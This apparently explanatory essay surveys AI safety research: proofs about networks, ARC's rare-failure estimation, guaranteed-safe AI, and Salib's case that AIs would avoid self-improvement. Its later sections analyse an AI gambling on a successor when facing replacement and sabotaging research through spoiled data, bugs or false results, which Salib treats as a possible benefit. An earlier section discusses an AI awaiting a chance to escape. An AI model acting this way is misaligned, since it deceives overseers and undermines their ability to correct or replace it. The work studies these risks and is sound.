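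These proofs show that it is possible to prove properties of some trained networks over a whole task, not just for small changes around one input. But the models had only one layer and did a task that a programmer could code in one line, and the shortest useful proofs still guaranteed only a little over two thirds of the models' accuracy.

### Estimates weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, is looking for something weaker than a proof, called a *heuristic argument*. Like a proof, it is based on the network's weights, but it lets researchers assume that quantities are unrelated until somebody finds a connection between them.

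This can make an enormous difference. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total error of 100. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about

√10,000 × 0.01 = 1

The second figure is only an estimate, and anyone who discovers that the errors tend to have the same sign has to revise it.

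The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. Testing estimates this poorly because the most important failures may be too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe exactly when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 100,000. Developers could measure how often each condition holds with a few million inputs. If the conditions are independent, developers could then calculate that a catastrophe happens once in 10 billion inputs, without having observed one.

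But suppose both conditions have a common cause that makes the second 1,000 times as likely whenever the first holds. The true rate is then one in 10 million, and a million tests would probably still show no failure. An AI waiting for a real opportunity to escape would have this kind of common cause, since recognising the opportunity would trigger everything else. ARC's method would have to find that connection in the weights, and if it didn't, its estimate of the failure rate would be too low.

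In 2025 Gabriel Wu and ARC's Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs. Hilton says in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods that use a model's internals did better than sampling inputs. The same year, Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured that for anything random sampling can estimate, some method that works from the network's structure can do at least as well.

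ARC reported progress on a simple case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network like Cotra's ten-weight example.) Halving the error of a sampling estimate takes four times as many samples. For very wide networks, ARC's method estimated the average output without running any samples and was substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. An assumption of independence should work best for random weights, and training creates the dependencies that the method would have to find.

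Trained models also contain facts with no deeper explanation. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives the example that "Obama" follows "Barack". A good argument about a language model has to include that association as an unexplained premise, but it must not include a plan to deceive people in the same way. ARC hopes to learn which premises to accept through a process similar to the model's own training. ARC's returning executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*, which seems right. The approach avoids the worst-case assumptions that ruined the compact proofs, but nobody has yet used it to estimate how likely a capable model is to do something dangerous.

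### Putting the guarantee around the network

Some researchers would leave the network opaque and prove things about what it is allowed to do. Omohundro suggested this to Yudkowsky in 2021 and developed it with the physicist Max Tegmark in a 2023 paper on provably safe systems. They wanted AI to write the programs and find the proofs, which people could check without trusting the AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, generalizes the idea by combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's actions against both.

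A heater controlled by a neural network can illustrate this. The specification is that the room never gets hotter than 25 degrees. The world model gives the temperature one minute later:

new temperature = temperature + 0.1 × power − 0.05 × (temperature − outside temperature)

If the room is at 24 degrees and it is 10 degrees outside, the new temperature will be 23.3 + 0.1 × power, so the checker allows any power up to 17. If the network outputs 30, the checker blocks it. The guarantee holds for any network, including one trained to overheat the room.

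The proof holds only in the world that the equation describes, though. If the sun comes out and adds half a degree, a power of 17 takes the room to 25.5. The proof has no mistake in it, but the equation leaves out the sun. A problem in the 2026 competition has the same limitation. Verifiers must prove that a neural network will keep a small drone stable, but they work with a second network trained to approximate the drone's physics, so a proof applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation does.

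The specification is even harder to write for a general assistant. A temperature is a single number, but nobody has a formula for whether a piece of advice harms someone. A specification that only forbade deaths would allow an AI to lie to everyone and take their money. ARC's plan has the same difficulty because it also requires a mathematically defined function that scores how good an output is. MIRI faced the same problem of writing down human values for its designed AI.

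Supporters can reply that it is enough to specify narrower things than harmlessness in general, such as that a robot stays in a certain area or that a program never reveals a password. The world model can also allow for what its designers don't know. If it includes up to half a degree of possible warming from the sun, the checker limits the power to 12, and the room stays below 25 degrees on sunny days too. The room will be slightly cooler than necessary on cloudy days, which seems acceptable.

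Safety proofs that rely on a model of the AI's surroundings work well for heaters, and probably for power grids and chip designs. They work less well for an AI that talks to people, because if the model allowed for everything a person might do after reading a message, almost no message could be proved safe. Requiring such proofs would therefore limit powerful AI to jobs whose dangers people can describe in advance. Such an AI could still be extremely useful, but companies would have to give up the general agents they sell now.

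The best-funded attempt to develop these ideas has recently narrowed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple in 2024 and planned to fund specialised AI systems that used the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA cancelled that part because, as Dalrymple explained in its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), general AI models were improving so fast that it made more sense to improve the tools. Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. It concentrates on a broader mathematical toolkit and on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

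Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because software is already a formal object, so much of the world model doesn't have to be built separately. It also matters for alignment, since a proof that a program has no exploitable flaw holds whatever the goals of the AI attacking it. AI progress also helps. Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code did most of the work, over two months, on Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. But secure software only limits what a misaligned AI can do, and doesn't stop it from persuading a person to let it out.

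### The AI's own successor problem

An AI that wanted to build a better version of itself would have the same trouble as its developers. MIRI's idealised agents had an explicit goal, but Löb's theorem kept them from trusting a successor that shared it. An AI made of opaque weights would face an earlier problem, because it has no statement of its goal to use in a theorem.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this would discourage AIs from improving themselves. He accepts the usual reasons to fear a superintelligence. People who give those reasons normally expect an AI to improve itself as soon as it can, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the original AI just as it would threaten people.

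In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and in training it learns to value bending metal into the right shape because that earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward code. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The original AI's values were never in the reward code, so reusing the code did not pass them on. To do that, the AI would first have to find them among billions of weights, which is the interpretability problem that people have not solved.

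Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to align what they build. He expects this order because most people can follow the argument that a powerful AI might be dangerous, far fewer can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at about human ability, at least if it were up to the AIs, and that people would have time to solve alignment first. If alignment turns out to be easier than he expects, AIs might improve themselves sooner, but people should also be able to solve it sooner.

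The last step assumes that alignment is equally hard for everyone. It may be much easier for an AI with a simple goal than for people, whose values are complicated. An AI that cared only about the number of paper clips could check a successor's plans by counting the clips they would produce. By this reasoning, self-improvement would be safest for AIs with the least human goals.

### Copying, gambling and solving alignment first

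An AI can become more powerful without changing its weights by running more copies of itself or running on faster hardware. It can confirm that a copy has the same weights by comparing the two files bit by bit. It could also write faster software to do the same arithmetic and prove that the results are the same. In these cases, even an opaque AI can be sure that its successor has the same weights, without understanding them.

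Salib gives two reasons why an AI's plan to improve by copying itself might go wrong. First, if its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, an exact copy has the same goal for itself and becomes a competitor. He expects such self-centred goals to be common because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. Second, large groups behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. He thinks faster hardware is less risky for the AI than copying, but says that building it might take so many actions that people would notice.

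The agents that attacked Hugging Face readily helped one another, which is some evidence against the first reason. Copying still has limits, because a million copies can do a million tasks at once but may not solve a problem that the original couldn't solve in any amount of time.

An AI might also accept the risk. Suppose it has a chance p of getting what it wants if it stays as it is. A more capable successor would succeed at its own goal with probability s, and shares the original's goal with probability q. If the original gets nothing from a successor with different goals, it should build one only if

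q × s > p

With q at 0.3 and s at 0.9, the left side is 0.27, so an AI with a 40 per cent chance of success on its own should wait. But if its makers plan to replace it next month and its chance is only 5 per cent, it should gamble. Salib points out that people will probably stop running old models when they have better ones, so many AIs could be in this position. He treats this as a reason for AIs to hold back human research, but it is equally a reason for them to hurry.

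Competition also makes caution less stable. People see the danger of building more capable AI and build it anyway, which Salib blames on an arms race. He thinks AIs might cooperate better, since there may be only a few of them at first and they could show one another their code. But he concedes in a footnote that they would have to be able to understand that code. Opaque weights would therefore make it harder for AIs to agree not to improve themselves, even though this opacity is also why they would want such an agreement. If even one AI cared little about preserving its goals, it could improve itself while the others waited.

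Finally, an AI could pause, solve alignment and then continue. Salib accepts this, and his prediction of a plateau depends on how long it would take. An AI has some advantages over human researchers: it can experiment on copies of itself and train a successor on its own judgements. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI might learn to understand and edit its own weights, or work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI. The second would revive MIRI's original plan with an AI as the designer. The AI would face the same limits on readable design as human designers, unless it was clever enough to get round them.

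An AI that retrained itself in small steps would still need to understand its own network. It could try to stop when its values began to change, but once they had changed, the new version would want to keep the new values. In a forum version of his paper, Salib doubts that an AI could foresee such a change unless it had solved interpretability and could monitor the relevant weights.

### What remains of a sudden takeover

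Salib's argument counts against the familiar scenario in which an AI of about human ability secretly rewrites itself into a superintelligence as soon as it can. That AI would have to copy itself, gamble that its successor would share its goals, or find out how to preserve them, which could take a long time. But the argument applies only to an AI that has long-term goals, recognises that a successor might not share them, and has some choice about whether to create one, so it offers no protection if people make the improvements.

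People are already using AI to help develop new AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They also come from a single company and don't measure how much faster the research became. People supervised the work, so the figures don't show that Claude could improve itself alone or that it would choose to.

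They do show how an AI can help build its successor without making the decision that Salib describes. It may have no long-term goals to protect, or it may simply do the task it is given. The improvement then continues whether or not anyone can prove that the next model will have the same goals, or good ones. How sudden the improvement is for people depends on whether they still have time to examine each model before it helps train the next.

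If an AI did fear its successor, it would have a reason to interfere with the research. Salib suggests that it might spoil data, add bugs to code or produce false results to mislead researchers. He considers this a possible benefit because it could stop people from building a superintelligence. But researchers who relied on such an AI to test the next model's alignment would not know that it was sabotaging their work, and they could not tell from its weights why the results were wrong.
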